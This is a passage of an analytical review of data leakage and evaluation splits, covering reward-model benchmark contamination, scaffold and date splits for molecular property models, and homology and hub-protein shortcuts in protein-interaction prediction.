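The first-generation models are a weaker comparison than their small drops suggest, because they started less than 10 points above the 50% that guessing would score with two responses to choose from. They lost about 60% of their advantage over guessing, while the 40M model lost 45% and its closest sibling 19%. All five models did worse, so the repeated letters may simply make an answer easier to read. Wang also says the design is imperfect and that the 40M model possibly, but not definitively, trained on benchmark data.

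A revised version of Skywork's report describes relevant checks, though it does not present them as a reply to Wang. The researchers had removed every training example that shared a 13-gram with an opening prompt in any of the benchmarks. They later searched prompts and responses together for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words, and had a language model examine the matches. They report that none of the new matches was real contamination.

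The JudgeBench instruction is longer than 13 words, so the first filter, if it worked as described, should have removed any opening prompt that contained it word for word. Exact copies are therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop, but reworded copies remain possible. Wang points out that a search for shared word sequences can miss a paraphrased question, or a multiple-choice question with its options shuffled or relabelled. Such searches also produce false positives. About 23% of the examples flagged in Skywork's first round merely shared common phrases with a benchmark.

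Wang's edit tests whether a model depends on a template, whatever the cause. A developer can use the same kind of edit on a dataset whose test questions all share a template, where no grouped split could hold the template out. The developer also needs a control, such as a model that cannot have trained on the template, to measure how much harder the edit itself makes the questions.

### RewardBench 2: new prompts and harder questions

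Using new prompts is another way to avoid overlap. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished messages that people sent to chatbots. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and removed any overlap. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

Some of those 20 points may come from a change in format rather than inflation in the old scores. In most of the new benchmark, a reward model must rank the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. The first Gemma-based Skywork model scored 93.8% on RewardBench. If it ranked the correct response above each of three wrong ones at that rate, and the comparisons were independent, it would get all three right 0.938³ = 83% of the time. It scored 75.8% on RewardBench 2, so up to 11 of the 18 points it lost could come from the format. The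 true share is probably smaller, because a model that fails one comparison is likely to fail others on the same prompt.

The subjects changed as well. Malik and colleagues modelled three of the six new domains on parts of the old benchmark, which allows a rough comparison for the two original Skywork models:

| Old category | New domain | Prompts in the new domain | Llama-3.1-8B, old and new | Gemma-2-27B, old and new |
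|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | Focus | New, from users | 87.3, 96.2 | 91.4, 93.2 |
| Safety | Safety | From an existing dataset | 90.6, 93.3 | 92.0, 94.2 |
| Reasoning | Math | New, from users | 96.2, 62.8 | 96.1, 70.5 |
| None | Factuality | New, from users | –, 69.9 | –, 73.7 |
| None | Precise Instruction Following | New, from users | –, 42.5 | –, 40.3 |
| None | Ties | Written by the researchers | –, 74.1 | –, 82.6 |

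Both models did better on Focus than on Chat Hard, even though Focus uses new prompts and more wrong responses, so new prompts don't lower scores everywhere. The low scores are in mathematics and in skills that the old benchmark hardly tested, such as checking whether a response avoids a forbidden letter. The models' familiarity with the old problems could partly explain the drop in mathematics, but the new problems extend to college level and the old category also included code. To isolate the effect of new prompts, an evaluator would need old and new problems of equal difficulty in the same format.

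A benchmark can also lose its value without any shared text, if developers choose their data and settings by its scores. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to the new benchmark. They see this as a possible sign that the other developers had fitted their models to the old one. In 2024, Skywork's researchers raised their models' RewardBench scores to 96.3 and 94.9 by filtering their data further, but they did not release those models, partly because they could not tell whether the gain was real or due to overfitting.

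RewardBench 2 also provides some evidence for Skywork's second generation. The 40M model scored 86.5 on it, while the best model Malik and colleagues tested scored 77.2. The benchmark came out in June 2025, shortly before Skywork released the model, so its prompts had little time to leak into the training data. The model may depend too heavily on JudgeBench's template and still be much better than its predecessors.

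### Shifting the prompts and shifting the responses

A reward model's accuracy can fall because the prompts are unfamiliar or because the responses are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, report an experiment that separates these two causes. They used 80% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to train reward models, and kept the rest for training a language model, Pythia-2.8B. They labelled all the pairs with ArmoRM as a substitute for human judgement.

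One reward model learned from UltraFeedback's own responses, which other language models had written, and another from responses by Pythia. The researchers then tested both on the prompts they had set aside for training Pythia:

| Reward model's training responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on Pythia's responses |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Pythia | 63.0% | 66.0% |

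The first model's accuracy fell 17.5 points when the responses changed, although the prompts and the annotator stayed the same. Even the reward model trained on Pythia's responses ranked only 66.0% of Pythia's pairs correctly, probably because two responses from one small model are often similar in quality. About 10 of the 17.5 points therefore reflect harder pairs, and the other 7 reflect responses unlike those in training.

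Mixing the training data recovered most of the loss. A third reward model, trained on Pythia's responses for half the prompts and UltraFeedback's for the rest, scored 64.0% on Pythia's responses and 75.8% on UltraFeedback's.

By contrast, accuracies on a separate set of UltraFeedback test prompts were nearly identical to those in the table. A developer who held out only prompts would thus have reported about 76% accuracy for the first reward model and missed its weakness on Pythia's responses.

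Prompts that differ in subject or difficulty are a harder test for reward models. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues survey reward models for reasoning tasks and conclude that many generalise poorly when the questions change in subject or difficulty, or when the reasoning changes in format. They consider reward models that output only a score to be more vulnerable to these changes than generative ones, which write an assessment first.

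These comparisons support a general advantage for generative models more clearly than an advantage in generalisation. When both kinds of reward model were used to choose among several candidate answers, the generative model's choices were more accurate by an average of 4.7 points on familiar kinds of task and 5.4 points on unfamiliar ones. The 0.7-point gap between those averages means little, because there are only nine comparisons and several rely on values read off graphs.

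### Should the test prompts be new at all?

Razin and colleagues question whether an outside benchmark is the right test for a reward model that will be used to train a language model. During training, the reward model scores only the responses that the current language model generates to a fixed set of training prompts. Its accuracy on other prompts and other models' responses has no direct effect on the result and may be misleading. They therefore define accuracy over the training prompts.

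The argument concerns the language model's training prompts, which may differ from the reward model's. The paper's own experiment used separate sets. If a developer uses the same prompts for both, testing on them is fair, because the reward model will be used on exactly those prompts. Holding them out would make the estimate too pessimistic, as Varoquaux's argument about known and new groups implies. The test responses should still be new and come from the language model being trained. Because that model changes during training, the reward model's accuracy on the initial responses may not predict its accuracy on later ones.

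The case for familiar prompts is weaker when developers use a reward model to pick the best of several answers for a user. The reward model then has to score answers to whatever users ask, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, so new prompts are the better test. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and performance at this kind of selection across 113 reward models.

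The benchmark was a much weaker guide to training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all did about equally well. Results dropped significantly when a reward model had trained only on Skywork data and the language model trained on prompts from another collection, Tulu 3. They dropped most when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even if the reward model scored high.

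The drop with Skywork data is consistent with Razin and colleagues' argument, but the two collections also have different responses and annotators, which could explain some or all of it. For their second generation of reward models, Skywork's researchers instead trained language models on prompts from their own preference data. A Llama-3.1-8B language model averaged 40.9 on four outside benchmarks when trained with one of the new reward models, compared with 34.4 with the older Gemma-based one. The new reward model may already have been trained on many of the language model's training prompts, yet the language model improved on prompts from elsewhere.

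A reward model can be accurate on the right prompts and responses and still train a language model poorly. Razin and colleagues built one that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses almost equal rewards. The language model Pythia improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, because small differences in reward give a weak training signal. They also prove that low reward variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. A developer choosing a reward model for training therefore needs to measure the spread of its rewards on the language model's own responses, as well as its accuracy.

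## Drug-discovery models: splitting by scaffold, cluster and date

When a molecule looks promising, drug chemists usually make dozens of variants that share its core and differ in the groups attached to it. A dataset of tested molecules therefore contains many close relatives, and a random split puts variants of the same molecule in both the training and the test set, as it does with prompts from one template. The usual alternative is to group molecules by their core, or scaffold. Researchers have compared scaffold splits with random splits and with splits by cluster and by date, and they disagree about whether scaffold splits are strict enough.

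### From a molecule to its scaffold

The standard definition of a scaffold comes from the chemists Guy Bemis and Mark Murcko. Their method removes a molecule's side-chain atoms, leaving only the rings and the links between them (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*).

For example, diphenhydramine, a common antihistamine, has 19 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Twelve carbons form two benzene rings, and a thirteenth joins the rings. The other six atoms hang from that thirteenth carbon as a chain: an oxygen, two carbons, then a nitrogen with two more carbons attached. The method repeatedly deletes every atom that has only one neighbour. The two end carbons go first, which leaves the nitrogen with one neighbour, so it goes next, followed by the two carbons and the oxygen. The process then stops because each of the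 13 remaining atoms has at least two neighbours. The scaffold is two benzene rings joined by one carbon, and every molecule that reduces to it belongs to the same group.

A molecule with no rings has no atoms left when reduced to its scaffold, so all ringless molecules share one "empty" scaffold, however different they are. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) divides these molecules by measured similarity into groups of at most 50.

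Researchers differ in how they assign scaffold groups to training and test sets. In *When Does Conformer Geometry Help?* (2026), Cheng, Jin and Zhang filled the training set first, starting with the largest groups, which leaves the rare scaffolds for the test set. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) followed a similar rule, and each of its 3,206 test molecules had a scaffold found in no other molecule in the dataset. In *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019), Yang, Swanson and colleagues put only the largest groups into training and distributed the rest at random. Two scaffold splits of the same data can therefore differ in difficulty.

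Moving whole groups can also unbalance the labels. Cheng and colleagues had to use random splits for two classification datasets because their scaffold splits produced test sets with only one class, which makes the AUC undefined.

### Why chemists hold out scaffolds

Similar molecules tend to have similar properties, so a model can often predict a molecule's properties well from its closest relative in the training data. A model that relies on this similarity will be useful to a chemist who wants to rank more variants of a series the model has already seen, and for that purpose a random split may give a fair estimate of its performance.

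Projects also move to new structures, for example when a series proves toxic or a competitor holds the patent. Yang and colleagues say the ultimate goal of these models is to find drugs from new classes of molecules. A model that relies mainly on similarity to molecules in its training data will do worse on new structures, and a random split will not reveal this. In *Chemical space separation*, Reimer, Do and Green (2026) therefore recommend scaffold splits for predictions about a new series, but not for further variants of an existing one.

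### How much the scores fall

Cheng and colleagues compared random and scaffold splits on three datasets from MoleculeNet, a public collection of chemistry benchmarks. They used XGBoost, a set of decision trees, with molecular fingerprints, which are lists of the small atomic patterns each molecule contains. Reimer and colleagues tested a neural network called Chemprop on the same datasets. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large mistakes:

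| Dataset | Molecules | Cheng and colleagues, random and scaffold | Increase | Reimer and colleagues, random and scaffold | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL (solubility in water) | 1,128 | 1.083, 1.492 | 38% | 0.66, 0.83 | 26% |
| FreeSolv (energy released on entering water) | 642 | 1.701, 3.107 | 83% | 1.23, 1.83 | 49% |
| Lipophilicity (preference for oil over water) | 4,200 | 0.881, 0.914 | 4% | 0.53, 0.57 | 8% |

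The two studies rank the datasets in the same order, although they use different models and assign groups differently. The size of the FreeSolv increase is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues' FreeSolv test sets held only about 64 molecules, and in two other sets of runs on scaffold splits, the same model's average errors were 2.939 and 3.240, which would have made the increase 73% or 90%.

Part of the difference between datasets may come from the property being predicted. Chemists have long estimated lipophilicity by adding up contributions from a molecule's fragments. The same fragments occur on many scaffolds, so a model can learn their contributions from one series and apply them to another. Solubility also depends on how tightly the molecules pack as a solid, which is harder to predict from fragments. Packing doesn't explain the FreeSolv result, though, because entering water from a gas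 involves no solid.

Another possible explanation is the make-up of the datasets. If every molecule had its own scaffold, a scaffold split would be equivalent to a random split. Reimer and colleagues found that scaffold splits made the training and test sets significantly less similar than random splits did on ESOL and FreeSolv, but not on Lipophilicity. Across eight datasets, the more molecules there were per scaffold, the less similar the two sets were (a rank correlation of −0.88).

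A large share of the molecules in a dataset can have a scaffold that no other molecule shares. In *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability*, Rapolai, Makgai and Arashi (2026) predicted which of 2,039 molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. The molecules have 1,102 scaffolds, and 843 of these occur only once, so splitting by scaffold leaves 41% of the molecules ungrouped.

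The best model's AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.959. This looks small beside the increases in the table, partly because AUC and error are on different scales. The chance of ranking a random positive below a random negative rose from 2.8% to 4.1%, an increase of nearly half.

The two AUCs also come from different procedures. For the random split, Rapolai and colleagues used one fixed test set and retrained the model 1,000 times on samples drawn with replacement, each omitting about a third of the training molecules. For the scaffold split, they drew 200 different test sets and apparently trained on all the remaining molecules. The random score may therefore be a little low, which would make the gap look too small. On a slightly cleaned version of the same dataset, the five models that Reimer and colleagues tested lost between 2 and 6 points.

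Rapolai and colleagues found that the 95% interval was 2.4 times as wide under the scaffold split, and they attribute this to the smaller number of independent groups. But the change of procedure could explain much of the difference, because only the scaffold interval includes the variation in difficulty between test sets.

### Is a scaffold split too easy?

Two different scaffolds can be almost identical. Benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms, and pyridine is the same ring with one carbon replaced by nitrogen. Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2024), in *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance*, point out that a scaffold split can put all the molecules with a benzene scaffold in the training set and all those with a pyridine scaffold in the test set. Nearly every test molecule could then have a very similar molecule in the training set, even though the two sets share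 no scaffold.

To measure the effect, they used 60 datasets from the US National Cancer Institute, each recording how strongly thousands of molecules slow the growth of one cancer cell line. They used three methods to divide the molecules into seven groups, and held out each group in turn. The first method grouped molecules by scaffold. The second was Butina clustering, which groups molecules whose fingerprints are similar enough to that of a central molecule. The third used UMAP, which compresses each fingerprint into a few coordinates while keeping neighbours close together as far as possible, and then clustered the molecules by those coordinates.

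They trained a linear regression, a random forest and GEM, a neural network that other researchers had pretrained on 20 million molecules. Their main measure was the hit rate, the share of molecules predicted to be active that really are. In one run on an ovarian cancer cell line, the hit rates of the linear regression and the random forest fell from about 80% under the scaffold split to 0% under the UMAP split. GEM's hit rate under the UMAP split was 11.9%.

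A hit rate of zero can exaggerate a model's failure, just as a detection rate at a fixed threshold can exaggerate a probe's. If a model's predictions on unfamiliar molecules shrink towards the average, very few will pass the threshold for "active", and a few errors determine the result. Here, however, the regression and the forest also did no better than chance over the full set of runs. All three models scored much worse under UMAP splits, and a later version of the study, *UMAP-clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, found the same after adding random splits to the comparison.

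Each model had 2,100 evaluations per split (60 cell lines, seven groups and five random seeds), but the UMAP runs all used the same seven clusters of largely the same molecules. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about those seven clusters than about UMAP splits in general.

Guo and colleagues prefer UMAP splits because companies screen huge libraries of molecules unlike those already tested. They cite a finding that over 97% of the scaffolds in libraries of made-to-order molecules were missing from libraries of in-stock molecules. But their own example shows that a new scaffold can be nearly identical to an old one, so this figure doesn't establish how dissimilar the new molecules are. They also didn't test any split's realism directly by comparing its estimate with results from a later screen.

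UMAP splits can also distort a score in two ways. First, the projection captures only part of the similarity between molecules. When it reduces a fingerprint of hundreds or thousands of entries to two coordinates, some similar molecules will end up far apart, and the boundary between two clusters can separate others. Second, the clusters can be uneven in size, and holding out a large one leaves less training data. Guo and colleagues' clusters differed in size, and for their single-run comparison they chose the cluster closest in size to the scaffold test set.

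Reimer and colleagues' results support the concern that UMAP splits are unpredictable. On BACE, a dataset of molecules that may block an enzyme, five models had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.88 under random splits and 0.49 to 0.61 under UMAP splits. On FreeSolv, all three models made smaller errors under UMAP splits than under random ones. Reimer and colleagues used seven clusters because Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester had recommended that number for the cancer data in *On the best way to cluster NCI-60 molecules*. There is no obvious reason why seven should suit FreeSolv, which has 642 molecules.

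Reimer and colleagues conclude that scaffold and UMAP splits are often hardly harder than random ones, but their analysis gives only weak support for this. They report that only 5 of 34 combinations of dataset and model scored significantly differently under scaffold and random splits, and all five used Chemprop. For the older types of model, they seem to have compared five scores with five scores. With so few scores, the smallest p-value their test can give is 2/252, or about 0.008, which rises to 0.27 after correction for 34 comparisons. The test therefore could not have found a significant difference for these models, however large the difference was.

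Their measure of similarity is also a poor detector of close relatives. For two fingerprints A and B, they calculate the Tanimoto similarity,

S(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of patterns the molecules share divided by the number that either contains. They then average this over every pair of a training molecule and a test molecule. Suppose a test molecule has a similarity of 0.10 to each of 1,000 training molecules. Replacing one of those with a near-copy at 0.90 raises the average only to 0.1008, although the near-copy might give away the answer. The similarity of each test molecule to its nearest training molecule would be more informative.

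Instead of relying on one split, SPECTRA produces a series of splits with steadily less similar training and test sets. The evaluator can then plot the score against similarity and read off the score at the level that matches the intended use. However, SPECTRA lowers similarity by discarding molecules, so the training sets shrink and part of the fall in scores comes from having less data.

### Splitting by date

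Companies keep records of when they tested each molecule, so they can split their data by date. In 2013, Robert Sheridan compared this approach with two others in *Time-Split Cross-Validation as a Method for Estimating the Goodness of Prospective Prediction*. Splitting by date gave the best estimate of how well models would perform on molecules that chemists had yet to test. Random splits overestimated performance, while a split designed to make the test molecules unlike the training molecules underestimated it.

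Sheridan's result makes sense if some new molecules belong to existing series and others start new ones. A random split tests the model almost entirely on familiar molecules, and a split by dissimilarity tests it only on unfamiliar ones. A date split keeps the mix that the company's chemists produced, like the share s of familiar templates in the earlier 40-template example.

Public datasets rarely include dates, so Yang and colleagues tested whether scaffold splits could stand in for date splits. They used an early version of Chemprop on four datasets from the drug company Amgen and one from Novartis, each with between 1,441 and 64,862 molecules. On average, scaffold splits gave scores closer to those from date splits than random splits did, and the researchers recommend scaffold splits when no dates are available.

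The results for single datasets are less reassuring. The date split was significantly harder than the random split on three of the five company datasets, but the scaffold split was significantly harder on only one. On two Amgen datasets, the date split was also significantly harder than the scaffold split, even though only the scaffold split prevents training and test molecules from sharing scaffolds. New scaffolds may still resemble old ones, as Guo and colleagues argue, and other things change over time, such as which properties the chemists are trying to improve.

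Yang and colleagues note that their results differ somewhat from Sheridan's. The two studies are compatible if a scaffold split is easier than Sheridan's dissimilarity split, which seems likely. A date split could then be harder than a scaffold split but easier than a dissimilarity split. Yang and colleagues' comparison is noisy because it uses only one cut-off date per dataset, although they reached similar conclusions when they moved the training and test periods through time.

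If Sheridan's finding holds more widely, some recent proposals will underestimate performance in an ordinary project. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* ranks scaffolds by their distance from the typical scaffold in the dataset and their distance from their ten nearest neighbours, weighted equally. The most isolated scaffolds, containing about 20% of the molecules, become the test set. This is a sensible way to find out where a model fails, but it gives a fair forecast only for a project that plans to work almost entirely on unusual structures.

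A date split also has limits, because it reflects one company's past decisions, and a change of strategy can make the next year unlike the last. Date splits raise further problems for jailbreak detectors because attackers react to defences.

### Does the split change which model wins?

Inflated scores do less harm if every model's score is inflated equally, because a developer would still choose the best model. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) provides the strongest-looking evidence that rankings are stable. It compared 11 strategies for choosing which of 41,127 molecules to test against HIV. The AUC of the underlying random forest fell from 0.854 under random splits to 0.832 under scaffold splits, and the rankings of strategies under the two splits had a Kendall tau of 0.964.

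Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Eleven strategies make 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.964 means exactly one pair changed places. Those two strategies were close together near the bottom of the list under random splits.

However, ten of the 11 strategies use predictions from the same random forest, so they all get worse when the forest does. The other strategy picks molecules at random. The result shows that the choice of split didn't affect how best to use one model's predictions, which is a narrower finding than stable rankings of different models.

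Guo and colleagues found that the best model by hit rate depended on the split. The random forest was slightly better than GEM under scaffold splits and also led under Butina splits, but GEM was clearly better under UMAP splits. A developer who compared hit rates on either of the easier splits would have picked the random forest. By AUC, however, GEM already led under scaffold splits, so the ranking depended on the metric as well as the split.

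Reimer and colleagues' table of scores allows a broader check because it covers several separate models on each of eight datasets. On six of them, the same model scored best under random and scaffold splits. On the other two, the blood-brain barrier data and a set on toxicity in clinical trials, Chemprop overtook a model that had led it by 0.01 or 0.02 AUC. With five splits per dataset, changes that small could be due to chance.

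Larger changes are likely when models differ in how much they rely on close relatives. *WelQrate* (2024) found that complex neural networks outperformed simpler models under random splits but lost most of this advantage under scaffold splits. A basic model using properties chosen by chemists held up well. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that the neural network, GEM, held up best, perhaps because its pretraining had exposed it to millions of other molecules. So a developer can't assume that either simple or complex models will hold up better on new scaffolds.

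*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* trained probes on the activations of a network that generates molecules and compared them with models using standard chemical features. On a measure of how drug-like a molecule is, the standard features scored 0.612 under a random split and the probe scored 0.586. Under a scaffold split, the standard features fell to 0.568, below the probe's 0.587. The probe had gained almost nothing from scaffolds shared between the training and test sets.

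### The scaffold of a prompt

In prompt data, the closest equivalent of a scaffold is the text left after removing whatever fills the slots. For example, "Write a message that persuades [person] to share [secret]" becomes "Write a message that persuades … to share …", and every prompt that reduces to those words belongs to one group.

Grouping prompts by template has some of the same weaknesses as grouping molecules by scaffold. A second template might begin "Compose a message that convinces", which differs from the first about as much as pyridine differs from benzene, so training on one and holding out the other would be a weak test. Freely written prompts have no slots to empty, so each forms its own group, and splitting them by group is no stricter than splitting them at random.

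The molecules in *KinDEL* (Chen, Danel and colleagues, 2025) resemble templated prompts especially closely, because each is made by joining one building block from each of three sets. The sets contain 378, 1,128 and 191 blocks, which gives 81 million molecules. Chen, Danel and colleagues trained models on a million of these to predict how strongly each binds to a protein. For one protein, a random forest had an error of 0.064 under a random split and 0.063 when they held out clusters of similar molecules. When they held out pairs of building blocks, so that no training molecule contained a held-out pair, the error was 0.154.

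Clustering by similarity thus missed a dependence that was easy to find from how the molecules were made. The researchers also measured the binding of 30 molecules kept out of training under every split. The correlation between the forest's predictions and these measurements was 0.69 after training under the random split, 0.70 under the cluster split and 0.16 when pairs were held out. The test molecules were the same each time, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop.

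The stricter split did not lower every score, however. The molecules in the library carry a DNA tag that identifies them, but a drug would not. On 33 molecules measured without the tag, the forest's correlation was 0.37 after the random split and 0.51 after the split by pairs. With so few molecules, the rise may be chance, but there is no sign that the random split inflated the score on the measurement closest to actual use.

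Prompt templates differ from scaffolds in several ways. A computer can derive a scaffold from the structure of any molecule, but a finished prompt doesn't show which words filled the template's slots. Unless the developer kept the templates, someone has to reconstruct them or cluster the prompts instead.

Molecules and templated prompts can also differ in which part determines the label. A scaffold is often a large part of the molecule and strongly influences its properties. In a templated prompt, the label may depend entirely on the text that fills the slot, as when "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". If a template appears equally often with harmful and harmless fillings, grouping by filling may matter more than grouping by template.

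Most importantly, molecules with the same scaffold have similar properties for physical reasons, which will still apply to the next variant a chemist makes, so a model can be right to rely on a familiar scaffold. A template in a safety dataset may go with one label only because its author wrote it that way. A model that has learned to treat such a template as a sign of harm will fail when a user puts a harmless request in the same words. Attackers also change their wording to avoid a detector, whereas molecules don't change their structure in response to a model's predictions.

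## Protein and genome models: splitting by sequence similarity

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string drawn from an alphabet of four letters. Evolution produces many new genes by copying old ones and gradually changing the copies. Sequences with a common ancestor, called homologs, therefore resemble each other and often have similar functions. After a random split, many test sequences have a homolog in the training set, and a model can do well by copying that homolog's label. *Ten quick tips for sequence-based prediction of protein properties using machine learning* (2022) describes a model that predicts which parts of a protein touch another protein. It reached an unrealistically high AUC of 0.92 on data that still contained homologs. A common remedy is to limit similarity, for example by allowing no two sequences to share more than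 25% of their amino acids.

### Predicting whether two proteins interact

In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) tested six deep-learning models that predict from amino-acid sequences whether two proteins interact. Developers of such models typically report accuracies of 95% to 99% on randomly split data. Bernett and colleagues doubted these figures because proteins interact through their three-dimensional shapes, which are hard to work out from sequence. They suspected that the models were copying the interactions of homologs or learning which proteins interact often.

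A protein that occurs in many pairs can leak labels from training to test data even without homologs. Biologists have recorded many partners for some proteins, known as hubs, and few for most others. In HUANG and PAN, two of the seven benchmarks in the study, hubs dominate the interacting pairs, while the non-interacting pairs draw on all proteins about evenly. As a result, most proteins occur only in interacting pairs or only in non-interacting ones. A random split of the pairs puts many of the same proteins in both training and test sets, so a model can predict an interaction whenever a test pair includes a protein that always interacted in training.

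Bernett and colleagues calculated how accurate this shortcut could be. In HUANG, 87% of the interacting test pairs and 86% of the non-interacting ones involve a protein whose training pairs nearly all have one label. A model that gets all of these right and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of 86.5% + 13.5%/2, or about 93.3%. The table compares this estimate with published results:

| Benchmark | Median published accuracy | Accuracy expected from the shortcut |
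|---|---|---|
| HUANG | 98.4% | 93.3% |
| PAN | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| RICHOUX-STRICT | 77.3% | 72.8% |

RICHOUX-STRICT reserves rarely occurring proteins for its test set, which weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. The estimates are slightly high because a protein that usually interacts doesn't always do so.

*Navigating the pitfalls of applying machine learning in genomics* (Whalen, Schreiber and Noble, 2022) isolates the effect with a simulation. The researchers generated networks with hubs and described each node by random numbers unrelated to its connections. With a random split, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) could still exceed its true value by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the random numbers identified individual nodes and the models learned which ones had many connections. When the researchers kept connected groups together, the models did no better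 than guessing.

To test whether real models could use this shortcut, Bernett and colleagues shuffled which proteins interacted in the training data. They kept each protein's number of interactions about the same and left the test set unchanged. The shuffled pairs contained no valid information about which protein binds which, yet accuracy was still, at best, 97% for the deep models and 89% for simpler ones. The shortcut was strongest in the HUANG and PAN datasets, but shuffling lowered scores only slightly overall.

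After the rewiring, a program that Li and Ilie (2017) introduced in *SPRINT* still had an AUPR of up to 0.84 on large datasets. This was unexpected because the program makes no direct use of how often a protein interacts. It raises a pair's score when the two proteins contain stretches similar to those in a known interacting pair. The high AUPR may arise because hubs, the proteins with many interactions, keep that many after rewiring, so a test pair made of two hubs still resembles more training pairs than other test pairs do.

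Simple baselines gave further evidence that the deep models had learned little about binding. Random forests whose only input was each protein's similarity to the others roughly matched four of the six deep models on the larger datasets. The other two overfitted and did worse.

The final test removed both shortcuts. Bernett and colleagues divided all human and yeast proteins into two blocks, with as little similarity between the blocks as possible. When they trained on pairs within one block and tested on pairs within the other, every method scored at or near chance. They also trained on pairs with one protein from each block, so test proteins could appear in training but never in the same pair. Most methods scored well again. The two training sets were about the same size, so a lack of data cannot explain why scores fell to chance in the first case.

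### A later model beats chance

Bernett and colleagues then built a "gold standard" dataset of 274,500 human protein pairs. They put dissimilar groups of proteins in the training, validation and test sets, removed close homologs within each set, and chose the non-interacting pairs so that the presence of a hub (a protein with many interactions) would not predict the label. The best existing model had an accuracy of 56%, against 50% for guessing.

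A later result suggests that the near-chance score on the strict split reflected the limits of the earlier models rather than the limits of the data. In *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, Sledzieski, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2024) used ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They left ESM2 unchanged and trained a small network on its internal representations, much as a safety researcher trains a probe. The network's accuracy on the same split was 63.1%, a gain of seven points, which is very unlikely to be chance with so many pairs. Fine-tuning ESM2 itself gave a lower accuracy, 60.4%.

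Some of the improvement may come from another kind of overlap. ESM2 had trained on about 45 million sequences, which probably included many of the test proteins or their homologs, though not the interaction labels. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* (2026) measures the effect of such overlap on a different task, recognising the functional units within proteins. The researchers varied only how much the pretraining data overlapped with the test set, keeping the architecture, amount of compute and later training the same. More overlap substantially raised the test score but hardly changed the training loss or validation results, so a developer who checked only those figures would not have noticed the inflation.

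Safety probes are applied to language models whose pretraining data may include public test prompts. Testing on newly written prompts can avoid this overlap, which splitting the probe's own data cannot remove.

### Two proteins, or a prompt and its generators

In 2012, Park and Marcotte sorted test protein pairs into three classes. Pairs in C1 have both proteins in the training set, pairs in C2 have one, and pairs in C3 have neither. Later researchers made the classes stricter by also counting a protein as present if the training set contains a close homolog.

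Performance can drop abruptly between classes. On Park and Marcotte's yeast data, the method in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* (2016) had an AUROC of 0.82 under cross-validation and on C1 pairs, but 0.62 on C2 pairs and 0.61 on C3 pairs, so almost all of the loss occurred when just one protein in the pair was absent from the training data.

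The right overall score depends on how common each class is in use. According to Li and Ilie's account, nearly all earlier benchmarks were close to pure C1. In a large database of human interactions, however, Park and Marcotte counted 19.2% of pairs as C1, 49.2% as C2 and 31.6% as C3. With accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃ on the three classes, the expected accuracy is

0.192a₁ + 0.492a₂ + 0.316a₃.

If the accuracies are 90%, 70% and 60%, overall accuracy is about 71%. A C1 benchmark would then overstate accuracy by 19 points, and a C3 benchmark would understate it by 11. The weights can also change which model looks better. In Li and Ilie's comparison at low false-alarm rates, the program PIPE2 scored below a rival when the three classes were weighted equally, but would have scored slightly above it if each class had been weighted by its share.

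A preference pair has a similar structure, except that it combines a prompt with responses from two generators. Suppose ten language models each answer 1,000 prompts, and an annotator compares every two answers to the same prompt. Ten models form 45 match-ups, so there are 45,000 preference pairs. If the evaluator holds out 200 prompts and two models, the pairs fall into six groups:

| | Both generators in training | One in training | Neither in training |
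|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in training | 22,400 | 12,800 | 800 |
| New prompt | 5,600 | 3,200 | 200 |

Only the 22,400 pairs in the first cell can go into the training set. The strictest test has 200 pairs, less than half a per cent of the data, and all of them compare the same two models. An evaluator who reports only that score loses much of the information and measures accuracy on only one pairing of models. Reporting the groups separately shows whether new prompts or new generators cause the drop in accuracy. Razin and colleagues' reward models, for example, lost accuracy when the responses changed, but very little when only the prompts changed.

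A generator whose responses win most of their comparisons is like a hub protein, because a model can often predict the label just by recognising the generator's style.

### Holding out only one side

If the split holds out the generators but keeps the prompts, another shortcut remains, and genomics has a close parallel. Gene activity varies between cell types, such as liver and immune cells, but a gene that is active in one type is often active in others. In *A pitfall for machine learning methods aiming to predict across cell types*, Schreiber, Singh and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on data from 55 cell types and predicted gene activity in another cell type. The networks seemed to improve steadily as they grew, up to 100 million parameters.

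The improvement with size disappeared when the researchers held out chromosomes as well as the cell type, so that the test genes were also new. The larger networks had memorised which genes tend to be active. With only the cell type held out, replacing each gene's DNA sequence with random numbers, the same in every cell type, produced the same improvement with size. A simple baseline, the gene's average activity across the training cell types, did better than every network.

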